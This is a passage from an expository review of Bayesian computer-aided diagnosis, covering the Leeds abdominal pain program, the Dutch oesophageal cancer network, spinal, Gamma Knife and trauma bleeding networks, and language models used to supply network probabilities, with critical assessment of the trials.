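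Bayes' theorem then magnifies the errors by multiplying the probabilities together. If doctors overstate by a fifth how often appendicitis produces each of ten findings, a patient with all ten gets odds of appendicitis, relative to the other diseases, that are about six times too high. Random errors would partly cancel, but doctors' errors probably run in the same direction, since doctors learn the classic picture of each disease and remember the patients who matched it.

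Experts' estimates may still be useful despite this result, which came from only six clinicians. Records also contain few cases of rare diseases. If the 600 earlier patients had the same mix of diagnoses as the 304 in the trial, only about eight of them had diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). For a disease that rare, an experienced surgeon's estimates could well be better than frequencies counted from the records.

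### What the doctors learned

In 1974 the team reported that, as a side effect of the program's success, the doctors in the trial had also improved. The share of inflamed appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4% during the trial. After the trial ended, the doctors' performance slipped back towards its old level.

The program's advice can't be the whole explanation, at least for 1971, when the doctors treated their patients without seeing it. But they had to take a fuller and more orderly history than usual, and they knew that someone would compare their diagnoses with the outcomes, and either could have made them more careful.

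A test of a simplified version of the system, published in 1975, found the same pattern. In the first five months, the doctors' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84%. When the team withdrew the computer's feedback, accuracy fell back towards its starting level. This suggests that the doctors had picked up a habit that needed regular reinforcement, more than lasting knowledge. They lost a recent gain, which is a milder problem than the loss of established skill that researchers have since looked for in colonoscopy.

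Gains could last if a hospital kept using the system. McAdam, Brock and colleagues (1990), in *Twelve years' experience of computer-aided diagnosis in a district general hospital*, followed 5,512 cases at a hospital that kept a small desktop version. Its junior doctors' accuracy rose by 10 to 15% in the first three years and stayed at that level for a decade, although the doctors kept changing. The perforation rate fell from 27% to 12.5%. Each new group of juniors presumably learned from the system while they worked there.

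Doctors may not need the computer beside the patient if much of the benefit comes from what they learn. de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, compared three kinds of help for inexperienced doctors, using 12,506 patients at two hospitals. Forms with live computer advice worked better than forms alone, and forms with a computer-based teaching package worked at least as well as those with live advice.

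### The 1986 study of 16,737 patients

The largest British test, reported in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), covered eight hospitals and more than 250 doctors. It compared a baseline period of about a year, before the system arrived, with a test period of about two years, and this time the doctors saw the program's output. By then the program ran on desktop machines such as the Apple IIe and drew on records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

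| | Baseline (4,075 patients) | With the system (12,662 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendices already perforated | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing surgery, per year | 313 | 174 |
| Serious management errors, such as delaying necessary surgery by a day | 0.9% | 0.2% |
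| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The difference in deaths was not statistically significant. Part of the gain in accuracy came from more first doctors writing down a diagnosis. Those who wrote none were counted as wrong, and their share fell from 14% to 2%. Firm but mistaken diagnoses also became less common.

The program was much less accurate than in 1971. Its top diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it and the team knew the outcome, or just over 70% when the count included cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter. Adams and colleagues point out that the original study relied on registrars, while the doctors in this study were more junior. These doctors also saw many patients in the emergency department, earlier in the illness, when there is less to find.

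#### Forms, computer and feedback

In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the package's parts. They divided 112 doctors into four groups. All used the structured forms. Some also used the computer, some received regular reports on their own performance, and some had both.

Paper forms alone raised the first doctor's accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, a gain of 11 percentage points. Adding the computer raised it by about eight more points, to 64.8%. With performance reports as well, every hospital averaged 68% or more. A statistical analysis of other results, including perforations and admissions, also found that forms and computers contributed about equally.

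A tired junior doctor may forget to ask whether the pain has moved, but the form has a box for the answer. Filling it in gives the doctor more of the relevant facts, whether or not anyone enters them into a computer. However, at some hospitals that kept using the forms when the computer was unavailable, perforation rates drifted back towards the baseline, so the form probably didn't account for all of the improvement.

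#### How far to trust a before-and-after comparison

A study that compares two periods can't rule out that something else changed between them. For example, a hospital might have hired better junior doctors or bought a new scanner. Adams and colleagues decided against randomly choosing which patients the computer would be used for, because the system worked by educating doctors, who would then apply what they had learned to patients treated without it. Instead, they checked that the types of patient and their rate of arrival were similar in both periods.

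People also tend to work better when they know they are being watched, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Adams and colleagues say introducing the parts of the package in stages corrected for this. Their argument is convincing for the difference between forms alone and forms with a computer, since both groups knew about the study, but less so for the first 11 points of improvement, from the baseline to the forms.

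The reference standard may also have changed. The study judged each first diagnosis against the diagnosis at discharge. The three hospitals with the computer in the emergency department admitted fewer patients once the system was in place (47.4%, compared with 55.8% before). A patient sent home with "non-specific pain" has no operation that could show the diagnosis was wrong, so some of the extra correct diagnoses may never have been rigorously checked.

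The surgical results are better evidence. A surgeon can reduce perforations by operating sooner on everyone, but then more operations will be unnecessary. Here both figures fell by almost half, which suggests that the doctors had become better at telling which patients needed surgery.

Liu and colleagues found only one randomised trial that met their standards for measuring the effect on care. It covered 5,193 patients and assigned groups of doctors to different kinds of support. Doctors without any aid admitted 42.8% of their patients, while those with support admitted between 34.2% and 38.5%. There was no clear difference in perforations or unnecessary operations. Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter analysed these patients in *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?* (1992) and concluded that the main benefit was recognising non-specific pain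 early.

But this trial may not be fully independent of the 1986 study. John Wellwood worked at Whipps Cross Hospital in London, which contributed 5,194 patients to that study and had a baseline admission rate of 42.8%. The match with the trial's figures is too close to be a coincidence, and the "unaided" group appears to be the baseline patients. If so, the trial's comparison with unaided doctors is another before-and-after comparison.

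### Sutton's test in Scotland

The strongest criticism came from Graham Sutton, who had worked with a Scottish group that used the system. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested two programs on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. The existing program, CAD-A, was right in 48 to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version, DIAG, was right in 56 to 62%. The doctors were right in 65% of cases at all three hospitals. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

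In the review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) criticized the earlier studies for poor design, selective reporting and "statistical naivety". Sutton accepted that patients had done better after the system was introduced, but attributed most of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback, and recommended that future work focus on these two.

The Scottish study had its own faults. It left out cases without a definite diagnosis, CAD-A had no categories for gynaecological or urological causes, and doctors made little use of the forms in the part that followed new patients. Sutton's conclusion also goes further than the figures support. They show that a hospital should not replace its doctors with the program, but nobody in Leeds had proposed doing so. A program that is right less often than the doctor can still help if it is right in some of the cases where the doctor is wrong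 and the doctor can tell which ones.

The system's benefit also depends on the doctor's experience. Sutton's clinicians started with a diagnostic accuracy of 65%, while the juniors in the 1986 study started at 45.6%. Hasman notes that many hospitals in a 19-country European project saw improvements like those of 1986. The centres that gained little were mainly those where a senior registrar or consultant saw the patient first. Overall, the evidence supports using the system to help beginners, but gives experienced surgeons little reason to use it.

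### Why the program travelled badly

The fall from 91.8% in Leeds to as little as 48% in Scotland has several likely causes. The first is a difference in how common appendicitis is among the patients, which the invented example can show. In the program's counts, 40 patients in 100 had appendicitis. Suppose the program moves to an emergency department where only 10 in 100 have it, because family doctors there send in milder cases. For a patient with both findings, the products are now 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6 and 90 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 5.4, so the true chance of appendicitis is 51%. The program, still using its old counts, will print 86%. Hasman lists differences in referral among the problems the developers met when they moved the system.

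Doctors elsewhere also used the same words for different things. If a surgeon in one hospital records "guarding" (tensed abdominal muscles) only when it is unmistakable, and a colleague in another records it at the slightest resistance, the Leeds shares are wrong for at least one of them. Hasman warns that this could make the program dangerous, and says new hospitals had to train their doctors before they could use it properly. The team had dropped inconsistent items, but this solved the problem only for the doctors it had studied.

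Some patients had diseases outside the program's list. Liu and colleagues reproduce figures showing that about one in ten patients who entered hospital through a British emergency department had a urinary or gynaecological problem. Neither category appears among patients admitted directly to a surgical ward, so a program built for the ward could not diagnose these problems correctly. At a rural Norwegian hospital, the program failed to classify 18% of cases, compared with 3% in Leeds, and was right 53% of the time, compared with 65% for the doctors. Later versions added more diseases, but Hasman says attempts to broaden the program did not succeed.

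Other tools for abdominal pain had the same problem. Liu and colleagues pooled tests of many such tools and compared their diagnostic odds ratios, which measure how well a tool separates the sick from the well. The ratio was about eight times as high in tests where the tool had been developed as in tests at an independent centre. It was three times as high when the developers ran the test themselves as when others did. A hospital considering buying such a tool should therefore give little weight to the developers' first results.

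### Why hospitals stopped using it

In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England began a trial of the system. Twelve months later, only two were still using it routinely. For *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) interviewed the people involved, from chief executives to clerks, and found that consultants had given little support, junior doctors disliked the system, and there was too little clerical help. Liu and colleagues report that doctors at another hospital used the computer for 64% of patients at first and for 10% once their interest had faded.

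Part of the problem was that the desktop version took about five minutes per patient, which Hasman calls far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. The doctor would spend 75 to 100 minutes a day entering facts they had already written on the form. In the 1986 study, Adams and colleagues found that doctors used the computer themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where they were meant to have its advice, even though a research assistant was often on hand to help. The assistant ran it in another 29.6%.

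Doctors also had little reason to ask for advice they didn't think they needed. Hasman cites a study of a different system, for treating fractures, in which junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right in less than 60% of cases. If doctors use a program only when they feel unsure, they will miss many of the cases in which it could help. Hasman's solution was to build such programs into the electronic patient record, where the data would already be available.

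Liu and colleagues calculated that, under their assumptions, a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer, but they still wanted a trial comparing the two directly. Software has since taken over the paper form's job of structuring patient records. *Computer-generated structured electronic medical records are preferable to conventional medical records* reports that, for patients with acute abdominal pain, the structured records were better and easier to read than those doctors wrote in the usual way.

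## The oesophageal cancer network: thousands of probabilities from two specialists

The Leeds team could count past cases because abdominal pain is common. Cancer of the oesophagus, the tube that carries food to the stomach, is rare in the Netherlands, and the Netherlands Cancer Institute treated only about 80 patients with it a year. Doctors there used a standard protocol, based on a few facts about the patient, to choose among treatments that ranged from removing the oesophagus to placing a prosthesis that lets food pass. Three-quarters of the patients responded well, and the rest had complications, some serious. Computer scientists at Utrecht University set out to build a system that would give more individual advice. They had too few records to count from, so they asked two of the institute's specialists, Berthe Aleman and Babs Taal, to estimate the probabilities. Clinicians' estimates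 had made the Leeds program less accurate, but the Utrecht team had no better source.

### Four variables and three arrows

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given those that point to it. In the Dutch network the arrows run from causes to effects. Four of its variables are the tumour's length, its depth in the wall of the oesophagus, the patient's ability to swallow, and weight loss. Long tumours tend to grow deeper and to block food, so one arrow runs from length to depth and another from length to swallowing. People who can't swallow solid food lose weight, so a third arrow runs from swallowing to weight loss.

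The arrows determine which facts count as new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of patients have a long tumour. Of these, 80% have trouble swallowing, compared with 40% of the others. Of all patients with trouble swallowing, 50% lose a lot of weight, compared with 10% of those without it.

Of 100 patients, 24 have trouble swallowing and a long tumour, and 28 have trouble swallowing and a shorter one. If a new patient has trouble swallowing, the chance of a long tumour therefore rises from 30% to 46%. If the doctor then learns that the patient has also lost weight, the chance stays at 46%, because half of each group has lost weight, leaving 12 and 14 patients. The swallowing trouble already accounts for the weight loss, so the weight loss adds no information about the tumour's length. The Leeds formula would treat the weight loss as separate evidence and give 58%. If the doctor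 knows only about the weight loss, the network calculates backwards along the arrows and gives 41%.

### How the tables grow

The drawback of this flexibility is the number of probabilities it requires. A yes/no variable with *n* yes/no causes needs 2 to the power *n* of them, one for each combination of causes. Two causes need four probabilities, five need 32 and ten need 1,024.

Variables with more than two values need more probabilities. The depth of the tumour has four values, from T1 (shallow) to T4, and depends on the tumour's shape and length. With only two shapes and three lengths, there are six combinations, each needing four probabilities, which makes 24. The largest table that the specialists had to estimate had 80 entries and covered the result of an ultrasound examination from inside the oesophagus.

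Builders keep the tables small by leaving out weak arrows. About 40 variables make up the part of the Dutch network that works out how far the cancer has advanced, and none of them has more than three arrows pointing to it. If they were all yes/no variables, one table covering every combination would have about a trillion entries, while the network's separate tables would need fewer than a thousand in total.

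The specialists found the arrows fairly easy to identify. In 11 interviews of two to four hours, the Utrecht team asked them what could cause an effect and what effects a cause could have. The probabilities were much harder, as van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2002) describe in *Probabilities for a probabilistic network*. Research papers contained many figures, but few fitted the network's probability tables. A paper might report how often a disease causes a symptom but omit how often the symptom occurs without the disease. Others gave the probability the wrong way round, such as the share of oesophageal cancer patients who smoke when the network needed the chance that a smoker develops the cancer.

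### Scales and gambles that failed

The team first tried standard methods from decision analysis. They gave the specialists a horizontal line marked 0, 50 and 100, with the question in mathematical notation, and asked them to mark several related probabilities on it. Aleman and Taal kept confusing the two sides of the vertical bar that means "given". They said the line gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to space their marks evenly, apparently because it looked right.

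The specialists next had to estimate frequencies, such as how many of 100 patients with a certain kind of tumour could swallow only liquids. They could hardly picture 100 such patients because the disease was so rare, although many people find frequencies easier than probabilities.

The third method used gambles. In one lottery, the specialist wins if a patient's tumour turns out to be longer than 10 cm. In the other, the chance of winning is a figure the interviewer sets, say 30%. If the specialist prefers the second lottery, the interviewer lowers the figure, and keeps adjusting it until the specialist has no preference. The final figure is the specialist's probability. Each probability took a long time to obtain, and many of the situations were rare or unethical to bet on. Witteman and Renooij (2002), in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, report that the specialists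 also disliked gambling with their patients' health, even hypothetically.

The team spent more than a year on these attempts. Van der Gaag and colleagues conceded that better training would have prevented some of the trouble, but doubted that any amount of training would make the gambles fast enough to elicit thousands of probabilities.

### A sentence and a scale with words

The replacement turned each probability into a question about one patient. For example: a patient has a polypoid tumour (one that bulges into the passage) less than 5 cm long. How likely is it that the tumour has reached the muscle layer of the wall, but no further? Beside the question stood a vertical line with numbers on one side and words on the other:

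| Word | Nearby number |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

The words came from earlier studies. The team asked one group of people which expressions they used, had a second group rank them, and worked out the distances between them from how similar a third group found each pair. The specialists could mark any point on the line, which helped when they used a word differently from the scale. Oncologists avoid the word "impossible" with patients, so to Aleman and Taal "improbable" meant 5% or less. They therefore put their mark lower on the line.

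The interviewers presented all the questions about the same kind of patient together, so that the specialists could give the easiest probability first and divide the remainder among the others. The two specialists discussed each question until they agreed on one answer. They relied more on the words when they were less sure.

They also invented a shortcut. After estimating the depths for small polypoid tumours, they said that patients with ulcerating tumours of the same size were "10% worse off". The team took this to mean that one in ten patients at each depth would move one level deeper. For instance, probabilities of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% for T1 to T4 became 27%, 39%, 22% and 12%. The team called such a relation a trend.

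Van der Gaag and colleagues report eliciting 150 to 175 probabilities an hour. But all 900 took five interviews of about two hours each, or about 90 an hour, so the higher rate presumably excludes explanations and discussion of the method. It also excludes the interviewers' work outside the sessions. They spent about ten hours preparing for each session and two to five hours processing the results, or at least 60 hours in total for about ten hours of the specialists' time.

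Witteman and Renooij gave 107 students eight probability puzzles. Half the students used the new scale, which has both words and numbers, and half used a scale with only numbers. The two groups made errors of similar size. Students who had the words found the puzzles easier and felt more certain of their answers, but their certainty was unrelated to whether they were right. The scale therefore makes a long and unfamiliar task bearable, but the confidence it gives an expert is no reason to trust the estimate more.

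### Reconciling the totals

The papers on this project give different sizes for the network, mostly because it kept growing. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), which reproduces a 1999 conference paper, gives almost 3,000 probabilities for the whole network and about 1,000 for the part that works out the cancer's stage. By 2002 the whole network had more than 70 variables and 4,000 probabilities, because it also covered the effects of treatment. The staging part, counted exactly, then had 39 variables and 900 probabilities. The team later added three variables for missing tests, which is why a further analysis has 42 variables and 932 probabilities.

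Witteman and Renooij write that the specialists supplied all 4,000 probabilities using the new scale, but the detailed account covers only the 900. Of these, 144 follow from the definition of the stages and are all 0 or 1, and the team calculated 241 from trends. Aleman and Taal judged the remaining 515 one by one.

The team could check 368 of the specialists' estimates against the records of 156 patients whom the institute had treated years before. Of these estimates, 250 (68%) lay within the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. This was a lenient test because some of the intervals were very wide, including one based on five patients that ran from 17% to 100%. Even so, almost a third of the estimates fell outside, which suggests that many were rough.

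### Which estimates deserve more time

A rough estimate is acceptable if changing it hardly affects the result. Sensitivity analysis tests this by varying one estimate at a time and recalculating the result.

Suppose that in 20 patients out of 100 the cancer has spread to the lungs, and that a CT scan detects 90% of these cases. Both figures are invented. The specialists estimated that the scan would wrongly show spread in 5% of the patients who don't have it. Among 100 patients, there would then be 18 true alarms and four false ones, so a positive scan means an 82% chance of spread. If the false-alarm rate is *x*, the chance is

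18 / (18 + 80x)

A false-alarm rate of 1% gives a probability of 96%, and a rate of 10% gives 69%. The detection rate matters far less, since raising it from 80% to 100% increases the probability only from 80% to 83%. An interviewer who has an hour with a specialist should therefore ask about false alarms.

The same principle works in a large network. When the analyst varies any one estimate *x*, the resulting probability follows a curve of the form (ax + b)/(cx + d), so the computer needs only a few calculations to draw the curve. In *Sensitivity analysis*, Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000) proposed using such results to guide elicitation. Experts would first give rough estimates, and the interviewer would then return to those that matter. The Utrecht team explained this to Aleman and Taal at the first session to reassure them that rough answers would do.

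*Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (Van der Gaag and Renooij, 2013; first published in 2001) applied the method to the Dutch network. Before any patient data were entered, only 206 of the 932 probabilities influenced the stage. With a patient's findings entered, the number rose to as many as 826, and the influential probabilities differed from patient to patient.

An error in an influential estimate may do no harm if the most likely stage stays the same. For one patient, the 5% false-alarm rate for lung scans could take any value from 0 to 100% without changing that stage. For another, the specialists had estimated that a CT scan wrongly shows tumour growth into the central part of the chest 5% of the time. Lowering this estimate by just 0.2 percentage points changed the predicted stage, and perhaps the treatment.

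No specialist can tell 5% from 4.8%, so questioning the specialists further wouldn't settle that patient's stage. A change that small can only matter when two stages are almost equally likely. It is more useful to show the doctor both probabilities, and perhaps to order another test.

Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, first published in 1996, had reported a more reassuring result. When they added random errors to the probabilities in networks for liver and bile diseases, even large errors did little damage. Similarly, MYCIN gave much the same treatment advice after its builders rounded its certainty factors. But Henrion and colleagues measured the average probability given to the true disease, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average while still changing the advice for an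 individual patient. Van der Gaag and Renooij conclude that sensitivity probably varies from one application to another, so builders can't assume that their own network will tolerate such errors.

### The test on 156 patients

The patient records were too few to supply the probabilities, but the team could still use them to test the network. For each of the 156 patients, they entered the recorded symptoms and test results, between 6 and 21 per patient. They then compared the stage that the network computed as most likely, out of six from I to IVB, with the one the doctor had recorded. The two matched for 80 patients (51%). The 1999 version of the network had matched 94 of 155 (61%), but both the network and the data had probably changed between the two tests.

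The team then went through the records with the specialists, including those of patients for whom the network had been right. Aleman and Taal decided that the recorded stage was wrong for ten patients. Some other records combined scan results from before surgery with a stage based on the surgeon's later findings, which the network did not have. Many records listed cancer spread to certain lymph nodes but not the test that had shown it. The network could use only test results as evidence, so these facts had no effect on its output. It also lacked variables for some of the tests that doctors had probably used.

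Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Model for Staging of Oesophageal Carcinoma*, give the results by stage before and after the team corrected the records and entered the missing facts:

| Recorded stage | Matches in first test | Matches after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| IIA | 34 of 37 | 37 of 38 |
| IIB | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| III | 24 of 44 | 34 of 47 |
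| IVA | 6 of 42 | 38 of 39 |
| IVB | 14 of 25 | 23 of 26 |
| All | 80 of 156 (51%) | 134 of 156 (86%) |

More than half of the improvement came from stage IVA, which depends on spread to those lymph nodes, so entering a doctor's conclusion about the nodes largely gives the network the answer. The paper warns that 86% is probably slightly too high, because the team entered the extra facts as certain, although the tests behind them can be wrong. In a stricter version described in the 2002 account, which added three variables for the missing tests, the network matched 132 patients (85%).

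The team had also used these patients to find the network's faults, so neither figure is an external validation. The first test understates what the network could do with complete records, and the second probably overstates it. Both tests concern only the stage, so they don't show whether the system would choose better treatments, which was the reason for building it.

Some of the faults lay in the network rather than the records. After the corrections, 13 of the 22 remaining mismatches were stage III patients whom the network placed in an earlier stage. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012) reports a different check, which needs no patient records. Specialists know that for 21 of the network's inputs, a worse finding should never make the cancer look less advanced. The network broke this rule for two of them, which explained its poor results for one class of patients. Each of the specialists'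 estimates may have looked reasonable by itself, but the contradiction appeared only when the network combined them.

### Group consensus and the spinal network

Two specialists who work at the same hospital may share habits. Because Aleman and Taal recorded only their agreed answers, nobody can tell how much they disagreed at first. A larger group, with each member's opinion recorded, can show where the experts disagree.

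Hill, Joyner and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*, used such a group to build a network for patients with low back pain. A few of these patients have a dangerous condition, such as cancer, an infection or cauda equina syndrome (pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine that can cause lasting damage). Clinicians ask about warning signs called red flags, but many patients with a red flag have nothing serious.

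The researchers recruited 16 clinicians. Eight missed the deadline for an online task, eight attended the first workshop and seven attended the second. The participants first chose and ranked variables, then scored the link between each pair from 0 (no relationship) to 3 (strong). They did this alone, discussed the results in a workshop and scored again. The researchers added an arrow to the network if the median score was high and the scores were close together. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 would qualify, but 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 and 0 would not, because the group disagrees even though the median is the same. In the last stage, participants estimated probabilities online.

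Groups can reach a single figure in other ways. For *Integrating Surveillance and Stakeholder Insights to Predict Influenza Epidemics*, five experts gave separate estimates and discussed any that differed by more than 20%. *Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network*, on survival with pancreatic cancer, combined the experts' answers in a linear pool, which is a weighted average. If three experts say 10%, 20% and 60%, a pool with equal weights gives 30%, a figure that none of them believes. Averaging stops a senior colleague from dominating the discussion, but it can also hide that one expert knows something the others don't.

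The spinal team also had to keep the tables manageable. Their study plan, *A Bayesian Network Decision Support Tool for Low Back Pain* (Hill, Joyner and colleagues, 2021), proposed filling some of them with a "noisy-OR" formula, which assumes that each cause can produce the effect independently of the others. If one cause produces a symptom 60% of the time and another 30%, a patient with both will have it with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. A symptom with ten possible causes then needs about ten estimates instead of 1,024. The arithmetic is the same as in MYCIN's rule for combining certainty factors, but here the inputs are probabilities and the builders state the assumption.

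### When experts are the reference standard

The finished network had 38 variables. Hill and colleagues had no large set of patients to test it on, so they checked it in three ways. Five spinal experts who had not helped to build it reviewed its variables and arrows. The researchers also compared it with published guidance, and they entered written cases and calculated the AUC. In the table, an agreement score of 1 is perfect, and the third column shows how many of the published signs and risk factors the network linked to the condition.

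| Condition | Agreement with independent experts | Published factors included | AUC on cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome | 0.85 | 5 of 7 | 0.96 |
| Cancer or other mass | 1.00 | 4 of 6 | 0.96 |
| Inflammatory condition | 0.91 | 4 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 0.34 | 2 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Infection | 0.86 | 7 of 9 | 0.60 |
| Nerve root condition | 0.93 | 1 of 7 | 0.59 |

The independent experts caught one serious fault. The network linked spinal fracture to bladder trouble and numbness, but not to severe pain or a history of cancer. Recordings of the workshops showed that the participants had distinguished fractures caused by accidents from those caused by disease, but the final diagram left this distinction out. The expert review served its purpose by exposing this omission.

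The same review failed for nerve root conditions. The experts agreed almost completely with a network that left out six of the seven published factors and did little better than guessing. The original group had concentrated on dangerous diseases and ranked the signs of nerve root trouble too low to include. The reviewers didn't agree on anything to add. Agreement on infection was also high, but the AUC was only 0.60. Hill and colleagues suggest that infection is hard to recognise because its signs resemble those of other conditions.

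The good scores also need some caution, because 16 of the 19 basic cases came from the same published framework that the researchers had used to check the network's content. A high AUC on those cases partly reflects agreement between two groups of experts. The perfect score for the inflammatory condition means very little, since it rests on only two cases and the variants the researchers made from them.

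Review by people who helped develop the network is even weaker. In *A Treatment Decision Model for Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, the specialists who checked the skin cancer network's probabilities had also helped develop the network. They could notice a number that didn't reflect what they meant, but they were unlikely to notice a mistaken belief they all shared.

### The Gamma Knife network and shared errors

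Finding mistakes that experts share requires outcomes that don't depend on their opinion. Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues (2026) had such outcomes for *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians*. Their network predicts how many months a patient will live after Gamma Knife treatment, which aims focused radiation at tumours that have spread to the brain. A neurosurgeon chose the arrows, and four other physicians approved them. According to the methods section, an algorithm proposed a first version for the neurosurgeon to adjust, but the results section credits the neurosurgeon with the whole diagram. The probabilities came from the records of 1,390 patients.

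Six neurosurgeons with 6 to 25 years' experience then predicted the survival of 350 other patients, and the network did the same. All the patients had died, so the researchers knew how long each had survived. The neurosurgeons had not treated these patients and worked independently, using the same information.

The network's predictions were wrong by 9.0 months on average, and the neurosurgeons' by 7.2 to 10.6 months. These are large errors for patients whose median survival was seven months. The network's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 14.9 months, worse than that of all six neurosurgeons, whose errors ranged from 13.0 to 14.4 months. The network was therefore within the physicians' range only on average error, although the paper describes it as within their range on both measures. Predicting the average survival for every patient would have given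 a lower root mean square error than the network's.

The neurosurgeons tended to underestimate survival. The network's errors were less one-sided, perhaps because its numbers came from records. But both badly underestimated survival for the patients who lived unexpectedly long. Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that the network and the physicians are both limited by current medical knowledge, and that some unrecorded factor may explain why these patients lived so long.

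That is plausible, but the similar errors don't prove it. When most patients live for months and a few live for years, almost any sensible prediction will be far too low for those few. A network built without an expert would probably underestimate survival for many of them too. Some evidence also suggests that the network used the available information poorly. A random forest, a purely data-driven method, had an average error of 6.7 months and a root mean square error of 10.8, although the researchers tested it by repeatedly dividing the data rather than on the same 350 patients. So part of the network's error may come from the neurosurgeon's diagram, or from grouping survival times into a few broad ranges. The nerve root result is clearer evidence of an inherited error, because the missing knowledge in that case can be traced to the experts' choices.

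### Language models as a source of estimates

The Utrecht team took a year to learn how to ask specialists for probabilities, and a language model can now answer the same questions. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) removed the probabilities from 80 published networks in medicine, business, engineering and other fields and asked models to fill them in. The models came closer to the published numbers than a baseline that treated every value as equally likely. GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, did best overall and on the medical networks. Two models designed for longer reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their ordinary counterparts.

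Aleman and Taal had found it easier to see all the probabilities for a variable together. Most of the language models did better with a separate question for each value. The researchers then scaled the answers to add up to 100%. Separate questions may have worked better because, when a model writes a list, the first number influences the rest.

The study used the published networks as its reference standard, so it mainly measures agreement with earlier modellers, whose numbers could be wrong. The models may also have seen these public networks during training. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating equal guesses doesn't qualify a model for use in healthcare, and they recommend treating its estimates as a starting point. Combining these estimates with as few as three simulated cases per network gave better results than the estimates alone.

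## The trauma bleeding network: structure from surgeons, numbers from patients

Badly injured patients sometimes bleed to death because their blood no longer clots properly. In *Early Identification of Trauma-induced Coagulopathy*, Perkins, Yet and colleagues (2021) report that 54% of patients with this condition died, compared with 5.5% of patients whose blood clotted normally. Giving plasma and other blood products early and operating quickly to stop the bleeding improve patients' chances. But this treatment can harm patients who don't need it, and it uses up scarce blood. The standard laboratory test for the condition takes more than an hour, which is too long to wait.

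Computer scientists at Queen Mary University of London and trauma surgeons at the Royal London Hospital therefore built a Bayesian network that estimates the risk from what a trauma team knows in the first ten minutes. Two surgeons, Zane Perkins and Nigel Tai, helped draw the network's arrows, and the records of 600 patients supplied the probabilities. This spared the surgeons the hundreds of estimates that the Dutch cancer specialists had to make. But the records did not include which patients had the condition.

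### A condition that no test measures directly

*Not just data* (Yet, Fenton and colleagues, 2014) calls a condition like clotting failure a latent variable, meaning that doctors observe it only indirectly, through symptoms and tests. The usual test for clotting failure divides the time a patient's blood plasma takes to clot by the time a healthy person's takes. A ratio of 1 is normal, and a higher ratio suggests a clotting problem.

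*Bayesian Networks for Evidence Based Clinical Decision Support* (Yet, 2013) explains why this ratio is an imperfect sign. The test uses only plasma, so it leaves out the platelets and the vessel wall, which also help blood clot. It measures how long a clot takes to form, but the main problem in these patients is that their clots are weak. Its designers meant it for patients taking the drug warfarin, not for the injured. An earlier model counted patients as affected only above a ratio of 1.5, although a patient with a ratio of 1.3 may have serious clotting problems.

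A model that predicts the test result will have these same faults, and its score against the test won't show them. In an invented example, 12 of 100 patients have the condition, and the test is abnormal in nine of them and in four of the patients without it. A model that predicted every test result correctly would score 100% against the test, but it would miss three of the 12 patients and raise four false alarms.

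Records of doctors' decisions can mislead in a similar way. Several older models predicted whether surgeons would amputate a badly injured leg. The models' output, as Yet points out, is in effect the percentage of past surgeons who amputated in similar cases, and some of those surgeons may have been wrong or worked before treatment improved.

### Drawing the arrows

In the surgeons' diagram, clotting failure has two main causes, damaged tissue and hypoperfusion (too little blood reaching the tissues). Arrows run from these causes to clotting failure, and from clotting failure to the laboratory results. In the network, an abnormal ratio is therefore evidence of clotting failure, but a normal one doesn't rule it out.

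Hypoperfusion is itself a latent variable. Its signs include low blood pressure, a fast heart rate and a high level of lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The trauma team can measure these within minutes, and can see or suspect injuries such as an unstable pelvis. The network uses these findings to estimate how likely each of the two causes is, and then how likely clotting failure is. The slow laboratory results helped the builders learn the probabilities, but a doctor doesn't need those results to use the network.

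The version that Perkins and colleagues published in 2021 has 14 inputs and five causes. The added causes are acidic blood, a low body temperature and dilution of the blood by fluids given before arrival. By then the team had searched the medical literature for evidence about each part of the diagram, and it put that evidence on a website for doctors to read.

### Labelling the patients

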